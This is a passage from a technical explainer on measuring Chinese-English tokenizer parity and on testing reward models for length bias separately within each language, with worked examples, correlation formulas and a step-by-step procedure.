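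The table also shows why tokens per word can't replace parity. GPT-2 and Phi-3 use almost the same number of tokens per Chinese word (3.54 and 3.44), but GPT-2's parity is more than 50% higher. XGLM looks much worse than GPT-4o by tokens per word but is better by parity. A likely cause is that the XGLM and Phi-3 tokenizers mark the start of each word with a space symbol. If the test feeds in Chinese words one at a time, this may add a token to each word that wouldn't be there in running text.

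Vocabulary size explains only part of the variation in parity. The GPT-4o tokenizer has about 48,000 more entries than the Qwen-3 tokenizer, but its parity is 1.27, compared with 1.02 for Qwen-3. A bigger vocabulary does help when the training text is the same. Kim and Jung trained tokenizers of five sizes on the same text in 101 languages and counted tokens per FLORES-200 sentence. The parities below are calculated from their counts for standard byte-level tokenizers.

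| Vocabulary | English tokens | Simplified Chinese tokens | Parity, simplified | Parity, traditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16K | 34.9 | 44.9 | 1.29 | 1.46 |
| 32K | 31.2 | 39.2 | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| 64K | 28.7 | 34.8 | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| 128K | 27.2 | 31.3 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| 256K | 26.3 | 28.4 | 1.08 | 1.22 |

Traditional Chinese uses 11% to 13% more tokens than simplified Chinese at every size. A tester whose data contains both scripts should measure them separately, because a single ratio would be too high for one and too low for the other.

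The choice of training text can affect token counts even for a tokenizer that only has to cover Chinese. In *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*, Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026) trained one 32,000-entry tokenizer on an English Bible and another on a Chinese Bible, then applied them to modern parallel sentences. The average sentence took 42 tokens in English and 71 in Chinese, a reported ratio of 1.71. Each language had its own tokenizer, so this ratio isn't parity in the strict sense. The Chinese sentences had about 40 characters each, so the tokenizer often used more than one token per character. A Bible probably lacks many of the characters and words in the test sentences.

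Kim and Jung list 151,665 vocabulary entries for Qwen 2.5 and 248,044 for Qwen 3.6, so the parity of 1.02 for Qwen-3 may be wrong for Qwen 3.6.

### When "parity" means something else

Chiu's toolkit also reports a measure called parity, but computes it on text that isn't parallel. The corpus consists of 100 Wikipedia articles in each language, about 50,000 characters per language, and the articles are not translations of one another. The formula is:

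TokLens parity = (Chinese tokens ÷ Chinese characters) ÷ (English tokens ÷ English characters)

This is the token cost of a Chinese character relative to an English one. A Chinese character nearly always costs more, because an English token typically covers several letters. To get from this figure to tokenizer parity, we have to allow for the smaller number of characters in Chinese:

tokenizer parity = (ratio of tokens per character) × (ratio of characters)

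Sharma uses the same decomposition for Sanskrit, and it can be applied to Chinese too. For the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, Chiu measured 5.09 characters per token in English and 1.7 in Chinese, so a Chinese character takes about 3.0 times as many tokens as an English one. Chinese needs about a third as many characters for the same content, so the ratio of Chinese to English tokens is about 3.0 × 1/3, or 1.0. This agrees with the 1.02 that Altıntaş and colleagues found for Qwen-3, whose tokenizer gets the same figures as Qwen2.5 in Chiu's tests. A tokenizer that uses the same number of tokens for the same content in both languages therefore scores about 3 on the TokLens formula, and a score of 1 would mean that Chinese took a third as many tokens as English.

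The paper's figures for Qwen2.5 in Chinese are inconsistent. The text gives a parity of 1.1, while the main heat map and an appendix table both give 2.4. The text also gives 2.8 characters per Chinese token, while another heat map gives 1.7. Even with 2.8, the formula would produce a parity of 1.8, not 1.1. The 1.1 figure is close to the parallel-text result, so it is easy to mistake for confirmation of that result.

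The 2.4 doesn't match the formula either, since the characters-per-token figures imply 3.0. The printed Chinese values for GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 are all about a fifth lower than the formula gives, while the printed Russian values for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 are nearly three times too high. These gaps would appear if the printed figures were plain ratios of token totals and the Chinese sample were about a fifth shorter than the English one and the Russian sample nearly three times as long. Chiu writes that the formula reduces to a ratio of token totals when the samples have equal numbers of characters, so the printed figures may be such ratios. The characters-per-token figures are safer to use because they don't depend on sample length in this way.

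### Checking the makers' rules of thumb

Two rules quoted earlier convert characters to tokens. DeepSeek's *Token & Token Usage* gives 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character. Qwen gives 3 to 4 characters per token for English and 1.5 to 1.8 for Chinese.

In the parallel sentences that Ziegler and colleagues used, the English averages 129 bytes, or about 129 characters, and the Chinese averages 120 bytes. That would be 40 Chinese characters if all of them took three bytes, or about 43 if a tenth of them are digits and Latin letters. To test the two companies' rules on a typical sentence, the table uses 43 as the Chinese length. It then applies the rates that Chiu measured on Wikipedia for the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 tokenizers.

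| Conversion rates | English tokens | Chinese tokens | Chinese ÷ English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's rule | 39 | 26 | 0.67 |
| Qwen's rule | 32 to 43 | 24 to 29 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5, measured | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3, measured | 25 | 23 | 0.90 |

By either rule, Chinese takes roughly a third fewer tokens than English for the same content (the midpoints of Qwen's ranges give a ratio of 0.71). Measurements on parallel text contradict this for Qwen. Altıntaş and colleagues found a ratio of 1.02, but the highest ratio Qwen's ranges allow is 0.89.

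The error is in the rule's range for English. Chiu's 1.7 characters per Chinese token is within Qwen's range of 1.5 to 1.8, but the 5.09 characters per English token is far above Qwen's range of 3 to 4. The rule therefore overstates the number of English tokens, which makes Chinese seem to need fewer tokens by comparison. Replacing the English midpoint of 3.5 with 5.09 raises the ratio from 0.71 to 1.03, so this error accounts for the whole gap.

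DeepSeek's rule has the same fault. It assumes 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character, but Chiu's figures for DeepSeek-V3 come to 0.19 and 0.53. With this tokenizer, Chinese may need about a tenth fewer tokens than English for the same content, rather than the third fewer that the rule implies. Even that is uncertain, because the estimate combines token rates from Wikipedia with a character ratio from other text. The same calculation gives Chinese-to-English token ratios of 1.14 for Llama 3 and 0.84 for BLOOM, while parallel text gave 1.29 and 0.93. The estimate of 0.90 for DeepSeek-V3 could therefore correspond to a true ratio of about 1.

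Neither company describes the text behind its rule. The English rates may be deliberately cautious, since a customer who overestimates a bill is less likely to complain than one who underestimates it. They may also reflect text with more code, numbers and names than Wikipedia, which would lower the characters per token. An error of this size may not matter much for a budget. Researchers running a length test can count tokens offline with the tokenizer that DeepSeek provides for download.

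### Why bytes come out nearly even

Ziegler and colleagues report that Chinese takes 0.94 times as many bytes as English. Altıntaş and colleagues report a parity of 0.94 for ByT5, which is also a ratio of bytes. The two results are not independent, because Ziegler and colleagues' sentences are a subset of FLORES-200.

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, call this ratio the byte premium and split it into parts:

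byte ratio = (Chinese bytes per character) × (Chinese characters ÷ English characters) ÷ (English bytes per character)

With the figures above, this is 2.8 × 1/3 ÷ 1, or 0.93. The result is close to 1 by coincidence, because the first two factors almost cancel out.

Bytes happen to work for Chinese and English, but not as well for some other languages. Hindi letters also take three bytes each, but Hindi needs nearly as many characters as English, so its text takes far more bytes. Ziegler and colleagues found a byte ratio of 2.59. On a different collection of parallel text, Arnett and colleagues found 2.37 for Hindi, 1.82 for Russian and 1.32 for Japanese, which mixes Chinese characters with phonetic ones. A test that counts bytes would need a new unit, or a correction, if it included Hindi.

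Chiu considers bytes per token a fairer comparison between languages than characters per token, while the 2025 paper by Arnett and colleagues rejects that comparison. It works fairly well for Chinese and English, because a text and its translation happen to take a similar number of bytes. The Qwen2.5 tokenizer averages about 5.1 bytes per token in English and 4.8 in Chinese, which suggests that Chinese needs 7% more tokens for the same content. The difference measured on parallel text is 2%. The comparison would fail badly for Hindi, because a tokenizer with equal bytes per token in English and Hindi would still use more than twice as many tokens for the Hindi version of a text.

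### A procedure for chatbot answers

All the measured Chinese-English ratios above come from FLORES-200 or a subset of it, or depend on a character ratio estimated from it. FLORES-200 consists of single sentences of edited prose, while chatbot answers run to several paragraphs and contain lists, code and informal language. A tester should therefore measure the ratio again on the kind of answer the reward model will score. Most of the following steps adapt Sharma's method.

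1. Sample a few hundred answers from the domain of the test. Take about half from Chinese conversations and half from English ones.
2. Translate each answer into the other language, keeping all its content and formatting. Have a bilingual reader check a sample for additions and omissions.
3. Count both sides of every pair by the same rules, without template tokens, in each unit of interest.
4. Add up the Chinese counts, add up the English counts, and divide the first total by the second.
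5. Compute a bootstrap interval for the ratio.
6. Repeat the token count with the tokenizer of every reward model and chatbot in the study.

It's important to measure the ratio between answers and their translations, rather than between answers the chatbot writes separately in each language. A chatbot may write fuller answers in one language, and the ratio would then combine how much it wrote with how many units each language needs for the same content. Length bias might have caused the difference in fullness, so this ratio could hide the effect the test is meant to detect.

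Translating in both directions matters because a translation tends to be longer than a text written directly in the same language. In FLORES-200 English is always the original, so Sharma expects ratios with English in the denominator to be somewhat too high, but didn't measure by how much. A tester can compute one ratio from answers originally written in Chinese and another from answers originally written in English, and see how far apart the two ratios are. The true ratio probably lies between them.

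The domain can matter more than any of this. With one pair of matched 64,000-entry tokenizers, Sharma found that Sanskrit took 1.04 times as many tokens as English in contemporary prose and 0.60 times as many in verse. Chatbot answers are unlikely to vary that much, but code moves the token ratio toward 1, as it does the character ratio. Suppose a tokenizer has a parity of 1.7 on prose, and an English answer has 375 tokens of prose and 375 of code. The Chinese version has about 638 tokens of prose and the same 375 of code, so the overall ratio is 1,013 ÷ 750, or 1.35. A ratio measured on programming answers would therefore be too low for ordinary conversation.

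Dividing the total Chinese length by the total English length gives a different result from averaging the ratios of individual answers. Suppose a short answer has 10 tokens in English and 15 in Chinese, and a long answer has 490 in both. The ratios are 1.5 and 1.0, which average 1.25, but the Chinese answers together are only 1% longer. The average also depends on which language is the numerator. Averaging English divided by Chinese gives 0.83, which corresponds to a Chinese-to-English ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.25. Dividing totals avoids this problem. Published figures use both methods. Arnett and colleagues' 2024 paper averages ratios for one corpus and divides totals for the others, which may explain some small differences between published ratios.

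The bootstrap estimates how much the ratio would change with a different sample of answers. From 300 pairs, a program draws 300 at random with replacement, keeping the two versions of each answer together, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the ratio of totals. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several answers share a conversation or prompt, the program should draw them as a group, because related answers provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Sharma handled a similar problem by also drawing blocks of 50 consecutive sentences.

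The sample doesn't have to be very large. On 1,012 sentence pairs, Sharma's intervals extend about 1% either side of the ratio (for example, 1.131 to 1.154 around 1.143). Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 200 pairs should give roughly 2% either side if chatbot answers vary about as much as those sentences did. Arnett and colleagues found that byte ratios from only 100 lines of text correlated at 0.955 with ratios from the full dataset. But that correlation is across 188 languages with ratios from 0.78 to 5.10, so it could be high even if the ratio for one language were off by 10%.

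The bootstrap interval doesn't account for the translator's habits. If one translator writes more concisely than another, every pair shifts in the same direction, which the bootstrap can't detect. Having a second translator translate 50 of the same answers would show whether this matters. Comparing the ratios for short and long answers would also be useful, because a single conversion factor assumes they are the same.

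### A reference answer in four units

The measurements above give better token counts for the earlier example answer than DeepSeek's rule did. At 4 characters per token, the 1,500-character English version has 375 tokens. The Chinese count is then calculated from parity, using three values that cover most of the measured range.

| Unit | English | Chinese | Length ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
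| Characters | 1,500 | 500 | 0.33 |
| Words | about 270 | about 330 | 1.2 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.00 |
| Tokens at parity 1.02 (Qwen-3) | 375 | 383 | 1.02 |
| Tokens at parity 1.7 (the Bible-trained tokenizers) | 375 | 638 | 1.7 |
| Tokens at parity 3.21 (GPT-2) | 375 | 1,204 | 3.21 |

The rate of 4 is an assumed round number between the makers' rules and the rate of about 5 that Chiu measured on Wikipedia. Using the same rate for different tokenizers is reasonable because Chiu's English figures for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 are almost identical (5.05 and 5.09). A different rate would change all the token counts in proportion, so the ratios would stay the same.

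The word ratio of 1.2 may be slightly high. Dividing a tokenizer's parity by its ratio of tokens per word estimates the number of Chinese words per English word. For ten of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, the result is between 0.96 and 1.18. Since the text and the segmenter don't change, every tokenizer should give the same result, so the spread gives an idea of how rough the estimate is. At the measured byte ratio of 0.94, the Chinese answer would have 1,410 bytes instead of 1,500.

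## How to test for reward-length correlation without mixing the languages

A tester can compute one pooled correlation between length and reward over all the Chinese and English responses, or a separate correlation for each language. The pooled correlation can be negative when length is counted in characters and positive when it is counted in tokens, even for the same responses and rewards. The separate correlations barely depend on the unit, so the tester should compute those first and combine them afterwards, if at all.

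### What a correlation ignores

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely reward follows a straight line when plotted against length:

r = cov(L, R) ÷ (s_L × s_R)

L is length and R is reward. The standard deviations, s_L and s_R, measure how widely each spreads around its average. The covariance, cov(L, R), is the average over all responses of (length − average length) × (reward − average reward). It is positive if longer responses tend to have higher rewards.

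The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. The shortest response gets length rank 1, the next shortest gets 2, and so on, and likewise for reward. If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's two ranks. Spearman can reach 1 even if the relation is curved, as long as reward always rises with length, and a few extremely long responses affect it less.

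Multiplying every length by 3 triples both the covariance and the standard deviation of length, s_L, so the Pearson correlation stays the same. The ranks don't change, so the Spearman correlation stays the same too. Measuring Chinese responses in characters or in bytes would therefore give identical correlations if every character took three bytes.

The same reasoning applies to token counts. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) measured characters per token in 30 languages, using sentences that were not translations of one another. Chinese, Japanese and Korean used roughly 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English. Like Chiu's per-character figures, these ratios don't show how many more tokens the same content takes in one language than in another, but Burkert and colleagues note that this doesn't matter when comparing tokenizers on a single language.

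In real responses, the conversion between units is not quite constant, mainly because of code, numerals and mixed text. Suppose one Chinese answer has 500 Chinese characters of prose, and another has 200 Chinese characters and 600 characters of code. The second is longer in characters (800 against 500) but shorter in bytes (1,200 against 1,500), so their ranking depends on the unit.

Switching tokenizers can similarly change the token count of Chinese prose a lot while leaving that of code about the same. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found that three recent tokenizers (Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss) average almost the same number of bytes per token on program code but differ widely on natural languages.

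A tester can check how much the choice of unit matters by correlating character counts with token counts within each language. Suppose reward correlates at 0.30 with characters, and characters correlate at 0.99 with tokens. Reward's correlation with tokens must then be between 0.16 and 0.43. The extremes are unlikely because they require reward to depend heavily on whatever makes the two counts differ, such as the amount of code. But a reward model that scores programming answers differently could move the correlation some way towards them.

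### What pooling adds

The covariance over a mixed set of responses splits exactly into two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within each language + covariance between the language averages

The average in the first part weights each language by its share of the responses. If a share p of the responses is Chinese and the rest is English, the second part is

p × (1 − p) × (average Chinese length − average English length) × (average Chinese reward − average English reward)

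With equal numbers of each, p × (1 − p) is one quarter.

The test concerns the within-language part, which is positive if longer responses score higher than shorter ones in the same language. The between-language part is calculated from four averages, the mean length and mean reward for each language, so it doesn't show whether reward rises with length within either language.

The difference in average length depends on the unit. For the reference answer from the previous section, it is −1,000 characters but only +8 Qwen-3 tokens. If the Chinese and English sets have the same content, the difference in the average reward that a reward model gives them is the language offset. Otherwise, the difference in average reward also includes any real difference in quality.

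An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that:

- half the responses are Chinese and half are English;
- reward and length are uncorrelated within each language;
- Chinese responses score 1 point higher on average;
- rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in each language;
- lengths average the same as the reference answer, with a standard deviation of one third of the average in each language.

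When length is counted in characters, the between-language part is ¼ × (−1,000) × 1, or −250. The pooled standard deviations, including the gaps between the languages, are about 624 characters for length and 1.12 for reward. Dividing −250 by their product gives −0.36. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a reward model with a correlation of 0.30 within each language.

| Unit | English average | Chinese average | Pooled r, if 0 within each language | Pooled r, if 0.30 within each language |
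| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | 1,500 | 500 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Words | 270 | 330 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Tokens at parity 1.0 | 375 | 375 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Tokens at parity 1.7 | 375 | 638 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Tokens at parity 3.21 | 375 | 1,204 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

From the fourth column, a tester would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalizes length if they counted characters, or that it rewards length if they used a tokenizer with a parity of 1.7. In the last column, the model gives longer responses higher rewards in both languages, but the pooled correlation in characters is negative. If Chinese responses scored 1 point lower instead of higher, every sign in the fourth column would flip.

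Using Spearman correlation doesn't solve the problem. If lengths and rewards follow normal distributions, the pooled Spearman correlation for the first row is about −0.37 even when there is no correlation within either language, because nearly all the Chinese responses rank as shorter than the English ones.

Choosing a unit that gives the two languages equal lengths removes the between-language part of the correlation, but the pooled result can still be wrong. With bytes, or tokens at parity 1.0, a true correlation of 0.30 comes out as 0.27 because the reward offset between the languages adds variation that length can't explain. Average lengths can also differ in real data, even if the unit gives equal lengths for equal content, because a chatbot may write fuller answers in one language.

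For any other equal-sized samples with no correlation within either language, the pooled correlation is

r = d × (k − 1) ÷ √[ (4 + d²) × (2c² × (1 + k²) + (k − 1)²) ]

where d is the gap in average reward divided by the standard deviation within a language, k is average Chinese length divided by average English length, and c is the standard deviation of length divided by its average. Both languages must have the same c and the same spread of rewards. The result is zero if either d is 0 or k is 1.

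A correlation within groups can reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, discuss it for experiments that measure each person several times. One of their invented datasets has five pairs of measurements for each of ten people. The correlation is 0.96 within people but 0.13 between the people's averages.

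### How large language offsets are

The most direct evidence on language offsets comes from Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. They scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, including Chinese and English. The English originals came from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and the rest from its multilingual version, which they say was professionally translated and checked by people. The prompts cover chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety. To analyze the scores, they used the response RewardBench marks as worse in each pair, because scores for the better responses tend to bunch near the top of the scale.

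They tested four reward models and four prompted judges, which are general language models asked to rate a response from 1 to 5. The judges' average ratings varied by about half a point between languages. Hindi averaged 3.71 and Italian 3.20, with Chinese at 3.33 and English at 3.25. The reward models also gave higher scores to responses in languages with less web text. Across the 23 languages, the Spearman correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average reward was −0.81. English had the lowest average reward, with Chinese close to it.

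The ranking by web text predicts only a small difference between Chinese and English and doesn't reliably predict its sign. The table averages each reward model's normalized scores over the four categories.

| Reward model | Chinese | English | Chinese minus English | Categories in which Chinese scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.17 | −0.30 | +0.1 | 2 of 4 |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | −0.81 | −0.46 | −0.4 | 1 of 4 |
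| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | +0.17 | −0.15 | +0.3 | 3 of 4 |
| Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.70 | −1.24 | +0.5 | 4 of 4 |

Three models scored Chinese higher than English, and one scored it lower. Only the model that scored Chinese lower did so in every category, so a language offset measured on chat prompts may be wrong for safety prompts. A tester has to measure the offset for the reward model and the kind of prompt in use.

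The signs of the gaps above are more trustworthy than their sizes, because the unit is unclear. Zhou and colleagues write in the text that they normalized scores within each model and category, but the caption to their scores mentions only the model. Normalizing each category separately would make its scores average zero across the languages, yet the safety average is negative in every language. The normalized values also vary about as much as they would if the unit were the spread of the language averages rather than the spread of individual responses. The gaps therefore can't be used as values of d in the formula for r.

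In their results, language alone explained between 0.7% and 16.5% of the variance in individual scores across the 16 combinations of reward model and category, with a median a little over 3%. The invented example is extreme by comparison, since language explains 20% of the variance in reward there. At the median share, the example's pooled correlation in characters would be about −0.15 instead of −0.36, which is still large enough to hide a modest length bias. However, these shares describe 23 languages together rather than Chinese and English alone.

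Developers can easily miss such offsets because they usually validate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the better response in a pair above the worse one. Both responses are in the same language, so the offset cancels out. For example, BTRM-Qwen ranked at least 90% of chat pairs correctly in each of the 23 languages.

The offset matters when a developer applies one cutoff to every language. Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff at the median score for each model and category and counted how many responses passed in each language. They report differences of up to 43 percentage points, although the difference is 44 points in one of their examples, where Skywork-LLaMA accepted 23% of the English responses to safety prompts and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Even among languages with a pairwise accuracy above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

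For one safety prompt, "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", Skywork-LLaMA ranked the better response first in both English and Ukrainian. But the worse response scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the cutoff only in Ukrainian.

Subtracting each language's average offset reduced the gap in acceptance rates, averaged over the categories, from 33.4 points to 11.6. Some of the gap remained because rewards are more spread out in some languages than in others (most of all in English), and because some items score unusually high or low in particular languages. Subtracting the averages completely removes the between-language part of a pooled covariance, since that part depends only on the averages. Unequal spreads still affect the combined correlation.

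Other evidence on offsets is mixed. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a newer reward model, gave scores with similar averages and spreads across languages to responses written by two chatbots. Those responses were not translations of one another, so a difference in quality could have hidden an offset. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that the same model's scores were fairly consistent across languages when the prompt was in Chinese, but less so for other prompt languages. *CroCo* uses the reward model only to rank responses within a language, so an offset would not affect its rankings.

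### A measured reversal

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the cause of the offsets. They suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain, and measured uncertainty by surprise. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the underlying language model assigned to it, and a response's total surprise is the sum over its tokens. After averaging over models and categories, they found that languages with more total surprise tended to have higher rewards, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81.

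They chose total surprise over the average per token because tokenizers split less familiar languages into more tokens. A harder language raises both the total surprise and the number of tokens, so dividing the total by the token count hides the difference between languages, as their figures for URM-LLaMA show. The last column below is the approximate number of tokens, calculated by dividing the total by the per-token average.

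| Language | Total surprise | Surprise per token | Implied tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 |

Total surprise is 2.6 times as high for Hebrew as for English, and so is the implied number of tokens. For this model, total surprise is almost proportional to token count. A correlation between total surprise and reward across languages could therefore equally be a correlation between token count and reward, which is the between-language effect that a length test needs to exclude.

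Zhou and colleagues argue that total surprise depends only on the model and the text, and that parallel text holds the content constant. They also found the pattern with measures that don't use token probabilities. URM-LLaMA predicts five qualities of a response, and languages in which these predictions disagreed more had higher rewards (a correlation of 0.73). This supports the idea that uncertainty is part of the explanation, but doesn't separate the effect of total surprise from that of token count.

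The per-token values are also strangely high. Guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would give an average surprise of 11.8 with natural logarithms, and a working language model should score much lower. Either the calculation contains an error or the figures use another scale, so the absolute values deserve little weight.

Still, the study provides examples of Simpson's paradox. On hard chat prompts, languages with more total surprise had higher average rewards from URM-LLaMA (a Spearman correlation of 0.50), but within each of the 23 languages, responses with more total surprise scored lower. Skywork-Gemma showed the opposite pattern on reasoning prompts, with a correlation of −0.66 between languages but a positive slope within all 23. Total surprise increases with response length, so the slopes within a language probably reflect length in part. Nobody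 seems to have published the same comparison for Chinese and English using length itself.

### Deciding which language a response is in

Separating the languages requires a language label for each response, and wrong labels partly mix the languages again. If 10% of the responses labeled English in the invented example were really Chinese, the correlation between reward and length in characters within that "English" group would be about −0.15, although the true correlation within each language is zero.

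Automatic language identifiers can fail badly on mixed text. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi safety prompts in English text, and a standard identifier labeled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. The mislabeling mattered because Skywork-LLaMA had a median score of −22.06 on the English prompts and −13.45 on the Hindi ones, so a cutoff set for English was far too lenient for Hindi. Each language's cutoff was set to accept 50% of its unmixed prompts, but the English cutoff accepted 75% of the mixed ones.

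Chinese and English are easier to tell apart because they use different scripts, but mixed responses are common in some settings. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral, describes early training runs in which outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers added a small reward if a classifier found the same language in all three parts of the text it checked.

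A single language label for a whole response can miss mixed languages within it. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model trained to reason in a target language, with a detector that passed or failed each response as a whole. The model's reasoning often contained Chinese and English words but still had enough of the target language to pass.

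A safer approach for a Chinese-English test is to remove code and formulas, as described earlier, and then compute the share of Chinese characters in the remaining text. The tester can use this share to sort responses into clearly Chinese, clearly English, and in-between groups, and analyze each group separately. The cutoffs are a matter of judgment, so it's worth trying more than one pair.

The prompt's language can't replace this label, because a chatbot may answer a Chinese prompt in English. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of training in Indian languages, found that when a prompt had received answers in more than one script, those in Latin script got 0.168 more reward on average than the others. The answers could also differ in correctness, length and formatting, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it shows that a correlation computed within each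 prompt can still mix languages.

### Correlating within each prompt

Pooling prompts causes the same problem as pooling languages. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a date, and the essays may also score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to length. The covariance again splits into within-prompt and between-prompt parts.

*PIKA* (2025) reports a single correlation of 0.31 between reward and length in characters across 5,000 prompts with five responses each. This figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. *PIKA* also compares responses within each prompt, and the highest-scoring response was the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The paper treats both figures as evidence that length is not the main factor, which is reasonable, but 30.8% still suggests some association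 with length.

If each prompt has several responses in the same language, a tester can subtract the prompt's average length from each length and the prompt's average reward from each reward. The correlation between the remaining deviations is the repeated measures correlation that Bakdash and Marusich recommend, with prompts in place of people:

r_within = Σ(L − L_p)(R − R_p) ÷ √[ Σ(L − L_p)² × Σ(R − R_p)² ]

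L_p and R_p are the averages for the prompt that a response belongs to, and the sums run over all responses in one language.

The alternative is to compute a correlation for each prompt and average the results, as Singhal and colleagues did with eight responses per prompt. This works poorly with few responses per prompt. With two, each correlation is 1 or −1 unless the lengths or rewards are tied. The formula above avoids this problem, though it gives more weight to prompts whose responses vary more in length.

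This influence is a reason to run the calculation separately for Chinese and English, even though subtracting prompt averages removes the between-language part. Adding a different constant to each person's data leaves the result unchanged, but multiplying each person's data by a different amount can change it. Converting characters to tokens multiplies Chinese lengths by more than English ones. Bakdash and Marusich write that applying a different linear transformation to each person's data leaves the result unchanged, but they illustrate this for a single person, using only addition or subtraction.

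Suppose the within-prompt correlation is 0.50 in Chinese and 0.10 in English, rewards have the same spread in both, and the spread of lengths within prompts is proportional to the reference answer's average length in each language. Pooling the two languages then gives a correlation of 0.18 if length is counted in characters and 0.34 if it is counted in tokens at a parity of 1.7, although neither language's own correlation has changed. Counting characters gives the English responses more weight because their lengths vary more in that unit, and counting these tokens gives the Chinese responses more weight for the same reason.

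### The procedure

1. Score every response with the reward model and count its length in at least two units.
2. Label the language of each response, not just of its prompt, and set mixed responses aside for separate analysis.
3. Plot reward against length for each language.
4. Within each language, compute r_within if prompts have several responses. If they have only one, compute the ordinary Pearson and Spearman correlations and say that differences between prompts may affect them.
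5. Compute a 95% bootstrap interval for each language by drawing whole prompts with replacement. If the Chinese and English prompts are translations of each other, draw both versions together.
6. Report the Chinese and English correlations side by side, along with the number of prompts and responses.
7. If a single figure is necessary, combine the two correlations last.
8. Report each language's average length and average reward separately, so that readers can see the size of any between-language effect.

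The plot in step 3 can show a relation that changes direction, which a single correlation can hide. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that human annotators tended to favor the longer of two responses when the lengths differed moderately, but the shorter one when the difference was very large. A reward model that learned this pattern could respond to length and still have a correlation near zero, even with Spearman, because reward rises and then falls as length increases.

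The number of responses per prompt affects precision in step 5. With N prompts and k responses to each, the repeated measures correlation has N × (k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations. Three hundred prompts with four responses each give 899 degrees of freedom, so a correlation of 0.30 would have an interval of about ±0.06. Unusual prompts can make the true uncertainty larger, so it is better to resample prompts than to rely on the formula.

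Published intervals may be too narrow if they ignore that several responses share a prompt. The Spearman correlations that Fein and colleagues report on RewardBench 2 include 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B (interval 0.247 to 0.289) and 0.369 for AllenAI-Llama-8B (interval 0.350 to 0.389). RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with four responses. The interval widths are close to what about 7,500 independent responses would give, so the calculation probably didn't allow for shared prompts.

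The usual method for step 7 is the Fisher transformation. It converts each correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), averages the z values, and converts the average back to a correlation. Correlations of 0.50 and 0.10 become 0.549 and 0.100, which average 0.325 and convert back to 0.31. Each correlation is calculated within one language before the averaging, so the unit can't affect the result by changing the relative lengths of the languages. Burkert and colleagues used this method to average correlations between pairs of raters. They also reported correlations between the automatic and human ratings for each group of languages, with bootstrap intervals, alongside the overall figure.

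If the reward-length correlation is 0.50 in Chinese and 0.10 in English, a combined correlation of 0.31 describes neither language well. The separate correlations also don't show that the bias is five times as strong in Chinese, because that comparison requires slopes and matched pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the length bias of prompted judges varied across their seven languages, so we shouldn't assume that results in Chinese and English will be similar.

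Even among responses to the same prompt, a correlation between reward and length may reflect content rather than length itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of checklist-based rewards in which 90.2% of the weight went to items about what a response had to include. Longer responses to the same prompt satisfied more of those items but did no better on items about what to leave out.

The tester can check the code for mistakes by multiplying every Chinese length by 3, leaving the English lengths unchanged, and rerunning the whole analysis. The correlation for each language and the combined figure should stay exactly the same. If any of them changes, the calculation is still mixing the languages somewhere.

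## How to compare the strength of length bias in Chinese and in English

A correlation shows how closely reward follows length, but not how much reward a longer answer gains. To compare the strength of the bias between languages, a tester needs to measure that gain in a way that doesn't depend on how many characters or tokens each language uses. One such measure is the change in reward when an answer doubles in length. A stricter test adds the same padding to the same answer in both languages. Nobody seems to have published either comparison for a reward model in Chinese and English, although several recent studies supply parts of the method.

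### Equal correlations, unequal gains

The gain in reward per unit of length is the slope of the straight line that best fits reward against length:

slope = r × s_R ÷ s_L

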